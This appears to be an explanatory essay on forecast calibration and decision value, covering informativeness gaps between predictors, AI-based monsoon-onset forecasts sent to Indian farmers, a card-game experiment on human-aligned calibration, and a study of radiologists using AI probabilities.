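A constant forecast of the base rate is calibrated, so a constant 0.5 has a CDL of 0, while the 0.4/0.6 predictor has a CDL of 0.2. Yet no user would be better off with the constant, and the user at 0.5 would lose 0.50 a day instead of 0.35. CDL compares a predictor with a corrected version of itself, so it does not measure resolution.

Calibration doesn't require knowledge of the subject. Hu and Wu describe a 1998 result by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in which a forecaster knows only past forecasts and outcomes, and an adversary chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the adversary can prevent calibration by making it dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 0.5 and wet otherwise. But a forecaster who draws each forecast at random from a suitable distribution will be close to calibrated in the long run.

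A provider choosing between two models therefore has to compare them directly. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, define the informativeness gap as the most any user could gain by trusting one predictor instead of the other. They limit the stakes by requiring that no action's payoff differ by more than 1 between outcomes. The 0.4/0.6 predictor has a gap of 0.3 over the constant 0.5, the gain for someone who earns 1 for guessing the weather correctly and 0 otherwise. The gap in the other direction is zero, so the provider can safely choose the miscalibrated predictor. If both gaps are positive, each model is better for some users, and the provider has to find out who the users are.

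The scale from 0 to 1 is a second limitation. Hu and Wu use it only to make decisions comparable, but a user's loss is proportional to the real stakes. Suppose the worst outcome for a dam operator costs €100 million more than the best. Even a CDL of 0.0001 then allows an average loss of €10,000 per forecast, or €3.65 million a year with daily forecasts.

It would also be hard to verify. If the sampling error is about 1/√T, a precision of 0.0001 takes about 100 million forecasts. Rare events need fewer, because their outcomes vary less from case to case. An event that happens on one day in a thousand would need about 100,000, which is still more than 270 years of daily records.

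## AI monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers: advice must beat what people already know

Relative economic value compares a forecast with the base rate alone, but farmers waiting for the monsoon know more than the base rate because they can see whether the rains have started. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the start of the rains to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The researchers behind the forecasts had to work out what would improve on the farmers' own knowledge and how to tell whether the forecasts had helped.

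The most important decision is when to plant. According to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), farmers who plant just after the rains begin usually get a longer growing season and higher yields. But a dry spell sometimes follows the first heavy rain, and seeds planted then may not germinate. A monsoon expert quoted in *The rains are coming* (Marcou, 2026) says badly timed planting can wipe out a large part of a farmer's savings. Farmers also decide which crops to plant, and on how much land, based partly on how long they expect the season to last. Some give up on the season and look for work in a city.

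Farmers had few forecasts to help them. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) predicts several weeks ahead when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south. But Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* that this date correlates little with when the rains start in the rest of the country.

The ministry sent its forecasts weekly by text message, with probabilities for up to four weeks ahead. In the first season, the monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, and media coverage suggested it would be early everywhere. From 29 May, it stopped moving north for more than two weeks. The forecasts had predicted the pause, and the Innovation Commission says that farmers had no other forecast of it. The programme cost about $0.027 per farmer, including producing the forecasts and testing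 the messages.

### Why farmers got probabilities

Aitken and colleagues use decision theory to work out what a forecaster should send to farmers without knowing their circumstances. Each farmer chooses an action, such as a planting date, and gets a payoff that depends on the action and the weather. The payoffs differ from farm to farm, and only the farmer knows them.

If the forecasts are calibrated, no farmer is worse off on average with the probabilities than with a yes-or-no message made from them, because a farmer who has the probabilities can always work out the message and act on that. This is an application of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953.

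If there is a 30% chance that the first rains will be a false start, a family that lives off its crop may find planting too risky, while a family with a secure income from elsewhere may plant. No single message of "plant" or "wait" suits both. Users with very high or very low cost-loss ratios had the same problem with ECMWF's single yes/no forecasts.

### What farmers know by late June

Whether farmers gain from a forecast also depends on how they combine it with what they already know. A farmer who does this perfectly can't lose by it on average, even if the forecast is badly calibrated, because they will correct for its errors. But other farmers simply adopt the stated probability and drop their earlier belief. Aitken and colleagues prove that a forecast will not harm these farmers, on average, if it meets two conditions. It must be calibrated, and it must already include any information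 S that the farmer assumes the forecaster has used:

P(weather | forecast, S) = P(weather | forecast).

In other words, S adds nothing for someone who has the forecast. Together, the conditions require the forecast to be calibrated within every group of cases that the farmer could tell apart using S.

The start of the rains shows why calibration over all years is not enough. In an area around 18°N, the historical chance that the rains start in the week after 26 June is 9%. A forecaster who says 9% for that week every year is calibrated. But if 26 June arrives and the rains have not, most of the possible dates have already passed, and the chance for the next week rises to 42%. (The two figures imply that the rains are this late in about 21% of years.)

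Suppose a farmer will lose L if the rains come and a field isn't ready, and can prepare the field this week for 0.2 L. A farmer who knows how late the rains are would prepare it. One who trusts the 9% forecast would not, and would lose 0.42 L on average. So a forecast can be calibrated over all years and still harm the people who trust it in years when the rains are late.

Aitken and colleagues call the updated forecast the evolving-expectations model. It starts from each area's past onset dates d₁, …, dₙ, taken from 124 years of rain-gauge records, and smooths them by placing a small bell curve N on each date:

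f(x) = (1/n) × Σ N(x − dᵢ).

As the season goes on without an onset, the model drops the dates that have passed and scales up the probabilities of the remaining dates so they still add up to 1. "Onset" here means the start of the first five-day wet spell typical of the local rainy season, provided no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. It must also come after the monsoon reaches Kerala, because farmers in focus groups did not regard rain in April or May as monsoon rain.

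A forecaster should not send out a forecast that can't beat this model. The usual benchmark, a fixed historical forecast, is easier to beat. By late June, it implies that the rains have probably started, even when farmers can see that they haven't.

The evolving-expectations model only approximates what farmers know. Some may have noticed local signs that the rain gauges don't record. The guarantee doesn't cover a farmer who sets this knowledge aside because they assume the forecast includes it.

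### Why the AI models were not good enough alone

Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, compared how well six AI weather models and ECMWF's physics-based model predicted the date of monsoon onset, mainly in central India. They started forecasts twice a week from May each year, whether or not the rains were near, so the test would include the kind of false alarms the models could raise in real use. Most AI models were trained on weather after 1979, which left few recent years for a fair test, so the researchers also ran the publicly available models on the years 1965 to 1978.

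Up to 15 days ahead, most models' predicted onset dates were about two days closer to the actual date than the historical average was. From 16 to 30 days ahead, most models were about as accurate as the historical average or worse, although some ensembles' probabilities still had skill at around three weeks. All the ensembles were overconfident, since onset usually occurred less often than the share of runs predicting it would imply.

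The 15-day forecasts of one AI ensemble, FuXi-S2S, beat the historical average on timing errors, misses and false alarms, but its probabilities had a negative Brier skill score, meaning they were less accurate than those of the reference forecast. Masiwal and colleagues had only three years of fair test data for this model, so the result could be due to chance.

The ministry's forecasts used two of the models, Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS. According to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, these two consistently beat the others. The benchmark gives weaker support for this, because Masiwal and colleagues found that no model was best across all measures and regions, and that the samples were too small for a definite ranking. Their choice was also partly practical. GenCast,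 for example, did well but needed about 100 times as much computing time as the other AI models.

Aitken and colleagues then tested NeuralGCM's probabilities against the evolving-expectations model for 2000–2024. The raw probabilities did worse. Recalibrating them on past seasons helped, but the evolving-expectations model still scored better on some measures at longer lead times, and also over all four weeks combined. So overconfidence was only part of the problem. More than a week ahead, the AI forecast failed the test for release even after recalibration, because it did not reliably improve on what a farmer could work out from past onset dates and the lack of rain so far.

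### What the blended forecast added

The forecast that farmers received combined both AI models with the evolving-expectations model. A regression turns the following inputs into a probability of onset for each of the next four weeks, and for any time after that:

- the log-odds of onset in each week from the evolving-expectations model
- the wettest five-day period that each AI model predicts, minus the amount of rain needed for an onset in that area
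- the driest ten-day period that each AI model predicts
- products of the log-odds and the five-day rainfall figures.

The regression's product terms give a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when the rains usually last. This helps because confirming an onset requires knowing whether a dry spell will follow within 30 days, and the AI models can't predict rain that far ahead. The product terms also reduce double counting, since the AI forecasts and the historical dates contain some of the same information. Fitting the regression to past outcomes also corrects the AI models' overconfidence.

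Aitken and colleagues scored the blend in three ways. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over the possible weeks. The ranked probability score (RPS) also accounts for distance, so if the rains come in week 3, a forecast of week 2 scores better than one of week 1. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen week with an onset got a higher probability than a randomly chosen one without.

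| Seasons and lead time | Compared with | Brier score | RPS | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past seasons, all four weeks | fixed historical forecast | 5–10% better | 20–25% better | 3–5 points higher |
| 2000–2024, one week ahead | fixed historical forecast | about 25% better | – | – |
| 2000–2024, one week ahead | evolving expectations | about 15% better | – | – |
| 2025, all four weeks | fixed historical forecast | about 20% better | about 20% better | 20 points higher |

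One week ahead, about 10 of the 25 points of improvement in the Brier score come from knowing that the rains haven't started. Farmers already know this, so the 15% figure better reflects what the blend adds. The gain over evolving expectations shrinks with lead time but lasts all four weeks in 2000–2024. In 1965–1978 the gains were smaller and lasted three weeks.

The blend's large gains over the fixed historical forecast in 2025 are mostly due to how badly that forecast did in an unusual year, since the blend was about as accurate as usual. The blend also beat the evolving-expectations model on all three scores that year, but one season is little evidence because a single pause in the monsoon affected most of the areas at once.

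The scores for 2000–2024 may be somewhat too high because the AI models were trained on weather data from most of those years, and the researchers chose the final version of the blend using the same period. But they left out each year in turn when fitting the regression, and they published the 2025 forecasts as they made them, so nobody could adjust them afterwards.

The 2025 scores also leave out some messages that came too late. The ministry kept sending forecasts until IMD declared that the monsoon had arrived, which IMD defines differently from the agricultural onset. In seven of the forecast areas, each about 200 km across, the agricultural onset came before the first message. In five more, one message went out one to three days after the onset. A farmer there who trusted the message would have kept waiting for rains that had already begun, which is the kind of harm the theory describes.

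### Why one harvest can't show whether a forecast helped

Aitken and colleagues argue that comparing the harvests or profits of farmers who are given a forecast with those of farmers who aren't can mislead, however many farmers take part in the trial. Their example is a regional flood. Suppose the forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood and, using invented costs, that precautions cost 30 and an unprotected farmer loses 100 in a flood. Without the forecast, nobody would take precautions.

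Acting on the forecast is worth 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 30 = 50 on average. But in any one season the flood either comes or doesn't, so the trial will show a gain of 70 or a loss of 30. Adding more farmers would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 50, because they all share the same weather. To estimate the average, the trial would have to cover many seasons and regions.

Profits can also be a misleading guide for farmers who want to avoid ruin. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a farmer who can insure against drought and whose income is as follows.

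| | No drought | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Without insurance | 100 | 0 |
| With insurance | 81 | 16 |

The farmer's utility is the square root of income, so losing the last 16 lowers utility far more than losing 16 out of 100. The chance of drought is 10%. Without a forecast, the farmer is better off uninsured, with an average income of 90 and an average utility of 9.

Now suppose that in 80% of years a forecast correctly rules out drought, and in the other 20% it puts the chance of drought at 50%. In those riskier years the farmer buys insurance, which raises average utility from 5 to 6.5 but lowers average income from 50 to 48.5. Over all years, average utility rises from 9 to 9.3 while average income falls from 90 to 89.7. Researchers who measured only income would wrongly conclude that the forecast had harmed the farmer.

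They propose counting changed decisions instead. Suppose the forecast meets the two conditions for taking it at face value, and the farmer always has a single best action. If the forecast leads the farmer to change action, the new action must have a higher expected payoff than the old one, given the forecast. So the expected number of farmers who change a decision in one season is at most the number who benefit over the long run. It may be lower because some farmers will only need to change their plans in other years.

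Decisions are also easier to measure than results. Pests, prices and luck affect a harvest but not the choice of planting date, so a trial needs fewer farmers to detect a change in decisions than a change in harvests. This holds only if the evaluator can record every decision the forecast might affect.

### Did farmers change their plans?

After the 2025 forecasts, the government surveyed farmers in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar by telephone. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports that 31–52% had adjusted their planting decisions, mainly by changing how they prepared the land and when they sowed. The survey, as reported, had no comparison group, and farmers change their plans every year as the rains develop. Some may also have told a government call centre that its message was useful just to be polite.

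Randomised trials of earlier forecasts give better evidence. The Innovation Commission counts six rigorous trials, and five found that farmers changed their behaviour. In Pakistan, farmers who received forecasts were less likely to irrigate or apply pesticide when heavy rain was coming. The exception was a trial in Maharashtra, where farmers received up to a hundred messages a month that mixed prices, crop advice and weather, so they may not have noticed the forecasts.

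The closest trial to the 2025 programme gave farmers in Telangana a monsoon forecast about a month ahead. Those who had expected a shorter season than the forecast indicated planted more land, added new crops and spent 34% more before the harvest. Those who had expected a longer season cut back. Food consumption rose by 7%.

Michael Kremer, an economist who worked on the forecasts, estimates that such programmes probably generate more than $100 for farmers for each dollar spent. At a cost of $0.027 per farmer, that requires an average gain of more than $2.70. Four trials found gains from forecasts of $5 to $141 per farmer, so the estimate is plausible, but it isn't a measurement of gains in the 2025 season. Kremer also co-founded Precision Development (2025), the nonprofit that designed the messages.

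### When a changed decision is a worse one

Counting changed decisions works only if farmers understand the forecast, as Aitken and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose planting now, compared with waiting, gains a farmer 3 if the rains last and loses 7 if a dry spell follows. The farmer should plant if the chance of lasting rain is above 0.7. A calibrated forecast puts that chance at 0.6, but the farmer reads it as "the rains are coming" and plants. The forecast has changed the decision, and the farmer loses 1 on average.

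An overconfident forecast does similar damage to a farmer who interprets it correctly. If it gives a probability of 0.8 when the true chance is 0.5, the farmer plants, expecting to gain 1, and loses 2 on average. A survey would count both farmers as helped by the forecast. The overconfident forecast might even score better, because more extreme probabilities often push more people across their thresholds.

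The number of changed decisions therefore doesn't show whether the forecasts were calibrated or whether farmers understood them. Calibration is easier to check, by comparing past forecasts with rainfall. Precision Development tested several rounds of messages with farmers, and the Innovation Commission reports that this helped improve the messages' design, but it doesn't show how many of the 38 million farmers understood the message correctly. People can also understand a probability and still use it badly, as radiologists did when AI probabilities changed their judgements without improving them on average.

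The Telangana trial offers a stronger test because it recorded what farmers expected before they received the forecast. The optimists then planted less and the pessimists planted more, whereas all of them would have planted more if they had treated any expert message as encouragement. Most therefore seem to have understood whether the forecast was better or worse than they had expected, though they could still have reacted too strongly or too weakly. The higher food consumption is reassuring, but the same warning about judging a forecast by one season's results applies.

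The theory also assumes that one farmer's decisions don't affect another's payoff. This is reasonable for a trial in a few villages, but less so for a message to 38 million people. If many of them switch to the same profitable crop, its price may fall, and a switch that would have helped a farmer who made it alone could leave all of them with less.

### The 2026 season

In May 2026, IMD launched its own AI-based system. Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, reports that it gives weekly probabilities up to four weeks ahead for 3,196 blocks (local administrative areas), with an error of around four days. An official quoted in Informist's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states* said IMD had never before given dates for individual districts or blocks.

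IMD had predicted that that year's monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*). It arrived about five days after the forecast's four-day margin ended, according to the Deccan Chronicle editorial *Monsoon* (2026). It then stalled in June. Sangomla (2026), in *India’s monsoon has hit a pause*, put rainfall at 38% below normal nationally and 62% below normal in central India. Saha and colleagues list weak local advice among the threats to small farmers' crops that season.

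The Kerala forecast is separate from the block forecasts, so its failure doesn't show that the block forecasts were wrong. Judging them would require comparing each week's probabilities with the local onset dates and with the evolving-expectations model. That model is an especially important baseline in a late year, because a fixed historical forecast becomes very easy to beat. Aitken and colleagues planned to publish their own blended forecasts throughout the 2026 season, which would let outsiders test the blend the same way.

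## A card game in which a perfectly calibrated AI helps some players more than others

An overseer often knows something that the AI adviser doesn't. A doctor has talked to the patient, for example, and a team leader knows which programmer was in a hurry. Calibration doesn't account for this, because it compares the AI's numbers only with the outcomes. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a sensible person who weighs a calibrated number against their own confidence may be unable to reach the best decisions. Two years later, they tested the idea with a card game.

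### When the same number means two things

The person first forms an opinion and then sees the AI's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the person rational if an increase in either their own confidence or the AI's never makes them less likely to act. For example, an overseer who holds back a software change that the AI rates at 0.4, even though they feel comfortable with it, should also hold back a change with the same rating that makes them uneasy.

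This can go wrong, though it seems reasonable. Suppose long changes make the overseer uneasy, while the AI reviewer looks for suspicious patterns and ignores length. Long changes are harmful more often than short ones, but most long changes contain a suspicious pattern by chance. Such a pattern is therefore strong evidence of harm in a short change but weak evidence in a long one. Here are 200 invented changes.

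| | AI's probability 0.1 | AI's probability 0.4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer at ease | 80 changes, 4 harmful (5%) | 20 changes, 16 harmful (80%) | 100 changes, 20 harmful (20%) |
| Overseer uneasy | 20 changes, 6 harmful (30%) | 80 changes, 24 harmful (30%) | 100 changes, 30 harmful (30%) |
| All | 100 changes, 10 harmful (10%) | 100 changes, 40 harmful (40%) | 200 changes, 50 harmful (25%) |

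The reviewer is perfectly calibrated, and the overseer's unease is a real sign of danger. But when the reviewer gives a rating of 0.4, the risk is 80% if the overseer is at ease and 30% if they are uneasy.

Suppose the loss is 1 for holding a change and 3 for passing a harmful one, so holding is better when the probability of harm is above 1/3. The best policy is to hold only the 20 changes in the 80% group, for a total loss of 20 + 34 × 3 = 122. A rational overseer can't follow this policy, because it means holding changes they feel at ease with and passing equally rated ones that worry them. The best they can do is ignore their own opinion and hold everything rated at 0.4, which loses 130. With no advice and no opinion they would pass everything and lose 150, and with perfect foresight they would lose 50. They therefore get 20% of the possible reduction in loss, compared with 28% under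 the best policy.

The reviewer's 0.4 is the exact frequency of harm among changes with a suspicious pattern, so the reviewer has made no mistake. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the problem can arise even when the AI gives the exact probability for everything it can observe. They construct infinitely many examples, though this doesn't show how common such cases are in practice.

### Human alignment and how to get it

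An AI has human alignment with a person if the event never becomes less likely when both confidences rise, or when one rises and the other stays the same. The maximum alignment error (MAE) is the largest violation of this condition:

MAE = max [P(y = 1 | h, a) − P(y = 1 | h′, a′)], over all h ≤ h′ and a ≤ a′,

where h is the person's confidence that the event will happen and a is the AI's. In the example it is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, from the two groups rated at 0.4.

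The MAE limits how much a person can lose by being rational. In the cost-loss model, the theorem of Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez implies that the best rational policy costs at most MAE × (L + C/2) more per case than the best policy of any kind. This limit can be very loose. In the example, it allows a loss of 1.75 per change, while the actual loss is 8/200, or 0.04. The theorem is most useful when the MAE is zero, because some rational policy is then as good as any other policy.

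One way to get alignment is multicalibration with respect to the person's confidence, meaning the AI is calibrated separately on the cases at each confidence level. To do this, the reviewer would have to know whether the overseer was uneasy about a change. It would then state 0.05 or 0.8 for changes the overseer was at ease with, and 0.3 for the others. The overseer would lose only 122 by holding every change rated above 1/3.

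To see why this is enough, suppose that the AI's number is within α/2 of the true frequency at every level of the person's confidence. Take two groups of cases, with AI numbers a ≤ a′. The true frequency is at most a + α/2 in the first group and at least a′ − α/2 in the second. The first frequency can therefore exceed the second by at most α, whatever the person's confidence was in each group.

With perfect multicalibration, the AI's number is the true frequency whatever the overseer's opinion, so the overseer can act on it. The monsoon forecasts had to meet the same condition for farmers who already knew that the rains were late. Alignment gives the overseer less. Like the ROC curve, it depends only on how the numbers rank the cases, so it doesn't make them safe to compare with C/L.

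But multicalibration, like ordinary calibration, doesn't guarantee useful advice. A reviewer that stated 0.2 when the overseer was at ease and 0.3 when they were uneasy would be perfectly multicalibrated, but the overseer would never hold a change and would lose 150.

### A first look at existing data

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in 15,063 answers from 471 people in the United States, on the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used (paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes). As the theory assumes, people raised their confidence more when the AI's number was higher, whatever they had thought at first. The city task had the least misalignment and was the only one in which people with the AI's help did better than the AI alone.

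This is weak support, because the tasks differ in many other ways. The income task had the largest error, 0.298, but people with help did almost as well as the AI, with an area under the ROC curve of 79.9% against 80.0%. The painting task had an error of only 0.058, yet people with help reached 82.0% against the AI's 86.7%.

The measured error also depends on how finely the analyst groups the answers. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) used four levels of human confidence and ten of AI confidence instead of three and eight, and the error for the income task rose from 0.298 to 0.673. With more groups, each contains fewer cases, so chance differences tend to be larger, and the maximum can reflect these as well as real differences.

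### How the card game worked

In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran an experiment in which they could control alignment. They recruited 703 people online. About 100 played in each of four groups, and the other 302 provided data for correcting the AI.

Each person played 24 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a card at random from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the drawn card's colour, and stated their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could revise both answers. A correct final guess won a point, a wrong one lost a point, and players received a bonus of £0.12 per point.

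The AI gave one of 12 probabilities, from 1/13 to 12/13. For each probability there were two kinds of pile, one with more red cards than the AI's probability implied and one with fewer by the same amount. Every player got both kinds, so the AI was calibrated by design. For example, when the AI's probability was 9/13, shown to players as 69%, the two piles averaged 45 red cards.

The groups differed in which 21 cards they saw. In the "towards" group, the computer favoured the colour that would move the visible share of red towards the AI's number. Each card of that colour was four times as likely to be picked as a card of the other colour. In the "away" group the computer favoured the opposite colour, and in the "no bias" group it favoured neither. The fourth group saw cards chosen as in the "towards" group, but with corrected AI numbers.

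The pull was strong enough to overshoot. The table shows roughly how many red cards a player would see on average if the AI's number were 69% and the two piles had 49 and 41 red cards. It also shows the errors that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured over all the piles.

| Group | Red cards seen out of 21, pile with 49 red | Red cards seen out of 21, pile with 41 red | Maximum alignment error | ECE |
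|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards | 11 | 18 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Away | 19 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| No bias | 16 | 13 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Towards, AI corrected | 11 | 18 | 0.12 | 0.033 |

In the "towards" group, for a given AI number, seeing more red cards was a sign that the pile had fewer red cards. A player who became more confident of red in response was moving in the wrong direction, like the uneasy overseer.

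The ECE did not reflect this. It was lower in the "towards" group than in the two better-aligned groups, so choosing a group by ECE would have led to a poor choice. All three groups had the same AI, and the differences in ECE are probably due to chance in the sample of games.

### What the players gained

The researchers checked how often players' final guesses matched the best guess, the colour that made up most of the pile. When the first guess was wrong, players in each of the two better-aligned groups ended on the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the "towards" group. When the first guess was right, they ended on it 1 to 2 points less often.

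Correcting the AI helped much less. Players with the corrected AI matched the best guess about 2 percentage points more often than the "towards" group, whether their first guess had been right or wrong. The evidence for a gain was strong when the first guess had been right but weaker when it had been wrong, where a gain was only 2.6 times as probable as a loss.

The correction is the better test because both groups saw cards chosen in the same way and only the AI's numbers differed. It cut the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, almost as low as in the "away" group, but the gain was far less than 15 points. Most of the 15-point gap therefore probably came from the difference in cards.

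Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tried to allow for the different cards each group saw by comparing only players whose first guess was wrong. But the groups made different mistakes, and the AI had a better chance of correcting those of the "away" group. For example, red is the best guess for a pile with 34 red cards. If the AI's number is 46%, a player in the "towards" group would see about 5 red cards and guess black, which the AI's number also favours. A player in the "away" group would see about 16 and guess red. Players in the "away" group would go wrong on piles like the one with 41 red cards, where they would see only 8 but the AI's 69% favours red, the right colour.

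The game tested only one way that misalignment can arise. One could argue that misalignment does harm in exactly this way, because the AI and the person are wrong together, but it can also arise in other ways, as it does with the long software changes.

The theorem doesn't explain the 15-point gap either. It shows that misalignment can lower the best score a rational player can reach, but Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated that score for each group and found that it barely differed. The players' actual scores differed more, so the gap must come mainly from how they used the numbers. People can combine two signals badly even when a good rule is available, as the radiologists did.

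The game is also artificial. Both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, so the threshold is always 0.5, and the computer picked misleading cards by design. Players may have trusted the AI too much, because they were told that it saw the whole pile but might make errors. Its number was about as informative as seeing 13 cards, fewer than the 21 the player saw. A doctor's or programmer's private knowledge could be more or less misleading than these cards, and the game doesn't show which.

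### Alignment makes the best policy easier to learn

Players might do better with more practice. Corvelo Benz and colleagues studied how alignment affects how many decisions a person must make to learn the best policy. They measured the person's total regret, meaning how much worse the person did than if they had always followed that policy.

Without alignment, a learner has to find out separately what to do for each combination of their own confidence and the AI's. With H levels of human confidence, B levels of AI confidence and T decisions, any learner can face a situation in which regret is at least of the order of

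√(H × B × T).

With perfect alignment, the best policy has a simpler form. At each level of their own confidence, the person should act when the AI's number exceeds some threshold. The learner only has to find the thresholds, and a method that always uses the one that would have done best so far has a regret of at most the order of

√(H × T × log T).

The number of possible AI values no longer matters. The card game has four levels of human confidence and 12 AI values, so the learner needs four thresholds instead of 48 separate rules.

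Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran learning programs on the recorded card games and on the data from the four older tasks. The three programs that assumed this kind of order had lower regret than one that learned each combination separately, except in the income task. They succeeded even in the "towards" group because they didn't require full alignment, only that the event became more likely as the AI's number rose at each level of the person's confidence.

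The 200 software changes meet this weaker condition, despite their alignment error of 0.5. The best policy is to hold changes rated at 0.4 when the overseer is at ease and to hold nothing when they are uneasy, and a program could learn it. A rational overseer would reject that advice because it is stricter about the changes that worry them less. Alignment therefore matters more for people who insist on a natural-looking rule than for a program that follows the records.

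The learners in this test were programs, and they saw the outcome of every round regardless of what they guessed. An overseer who holds back a change, by contrast, may never find out whether it would have caused harm.

### What the overseer has to know

To decide whether to act, the overseer should compare C/L with how often the event occurs among cases where the AI gives the same number and the overseer holds the same opinion. In the example, that frequency is 80% or 30%, depending on the overseer's opinion, instead of 40%. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, likewise conclude that calibrating the AI on its own information is not enough when the person has more.

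A general formula for combining the two opinions can't replace these frequencies. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for turning two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes/no answer will sometimes be less accurate than the least accurate adviser, unless it essentially always follows the same adviser. The right way to combine two calibrated opinions depends on how their errors are correlated, which neither adviser's record shows by itself.

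Software that learns from past cases how to combine the AI's probabilities with the person's judgment also needs the person's confidence. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that if the software gets only the person's answer, such as "harmful", even the best combination generally loses calibration within the groups of cases that the person can tell apart, because the answer doesn't show how sure the person was. Software could instead decide whether the person or the AI handles each case. It would have to identify the cases where the person is better than the AI, which may be impossible if the person relies on things the software can't observe.

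So the overseer has to record an opinion before looking at the AI's number. The correction in the card game used records of this kind from 302 extra players. The researchers sorted the players' rounds by initial confidence, from "very low" to "very high", and divided each level into five equal groups by the AI's number. The average share of red cards in each group became the corrected number. The researchers knew the true share of red in every pile, but an overseer sees only whether each change turned out to be harmful, and so needs more cases for the same precision.

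Low thresholds make this harder. If the threshold is 0.02 and the true frequency for some combination is 0.03, the overseer needs about 1,200 cases of that combination before the gap is twice the standard error. If there are four equally common combinations, the overseer needs nearly 5,000 changes in total.

The records can also go out of date, because working with an AI can change how people use probabilities. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, nearly half of the novices' initial judgments were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. Among those who practised with a cautious AI, that share fell below 40%. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by Li and others in which people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's average confidence and stayed there. An overseer's "very sure" may therefore mean something different after a few months with the adviser, and a correction based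 on the earlier records would then be wrong.

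## Radiologists given AI probabilities: better information, no better diagnoses

The players in the card game were amateurs, and the computer was programmed to pick misleading cards for some of them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave AI probabilities to 227 professional radiologists reading real chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, and they changed their judgments after seeing its probabilities, but their diagnoses were no better on average.

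### How the experiment worked

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. The experiment had four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image, so a radiologist with the history had information the AI lacked.

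The radiologists used a slider to give the probability that each possible finding was present. They also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings. One is airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood. The other covers abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so each of them worked in all four conditions. But someone who reads the same X-ray twice may remember it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran three versions:

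- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays, 15 in each condition, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists each read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it.

Only the second and third versions show how the AI changes one person's opinion of one X-ray. The third can't separate the AI's effect from the effect of looking at the X-ray a second time.

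Most chest findings have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it mainly when they already suspect the finding. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest specialists to read every X-ray with the patient's history, and counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. By this standard, the two main findings were present in 14.7% of cases. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the five specialists, who could all be wrong. In about 30% of cases, their average was not statistically distinguishable from 50%.

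### Were the AI's probabilities calibrated?

Agarwal and colleagues report no ECE for the AI and don't compare its probabilities with how often the findings were present, but their averages suggest it was badly calibrated. In the first version, the AI's average probability was about 0.31, while airspace opacity was present in about 16% of cases and the heart and chest abnormalities in about 13%.

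The paper doesn't state which findings the 0.31 covers. If it covers these two, the AI's probabilities were on average about twice as high as they should have been, and its ECE was at least 0.16, because the average gap between predicted and observed rates can't be smaller than the gap between their averages.

The radiologists had some reason to take the numbers literally. Before starting, they had to answer a question about whether 80% means that the AI predicts the finding would be present in 80 cases out of 100. They also saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output. So the study probably tested informative but inflated probabilities, and it can't show how radiologists would have done with calibrated ones.

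### Where the AI helped and where it harmed

The AI's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining the AI's probability with the radiologist's own gave an AUC of 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists. The AI and the radiologists therefore each had some information that the other lacked.

When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own moved 18.3% closer to the AI's. But the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the specialists' verdict (counted as 0 or 1) hardly changed. It was 0.226 with the X-ray alone and 0.003 higher with the AI, a difference smaller than its standard error. Clinical history reduced the distance by 0.009, or 4.0%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

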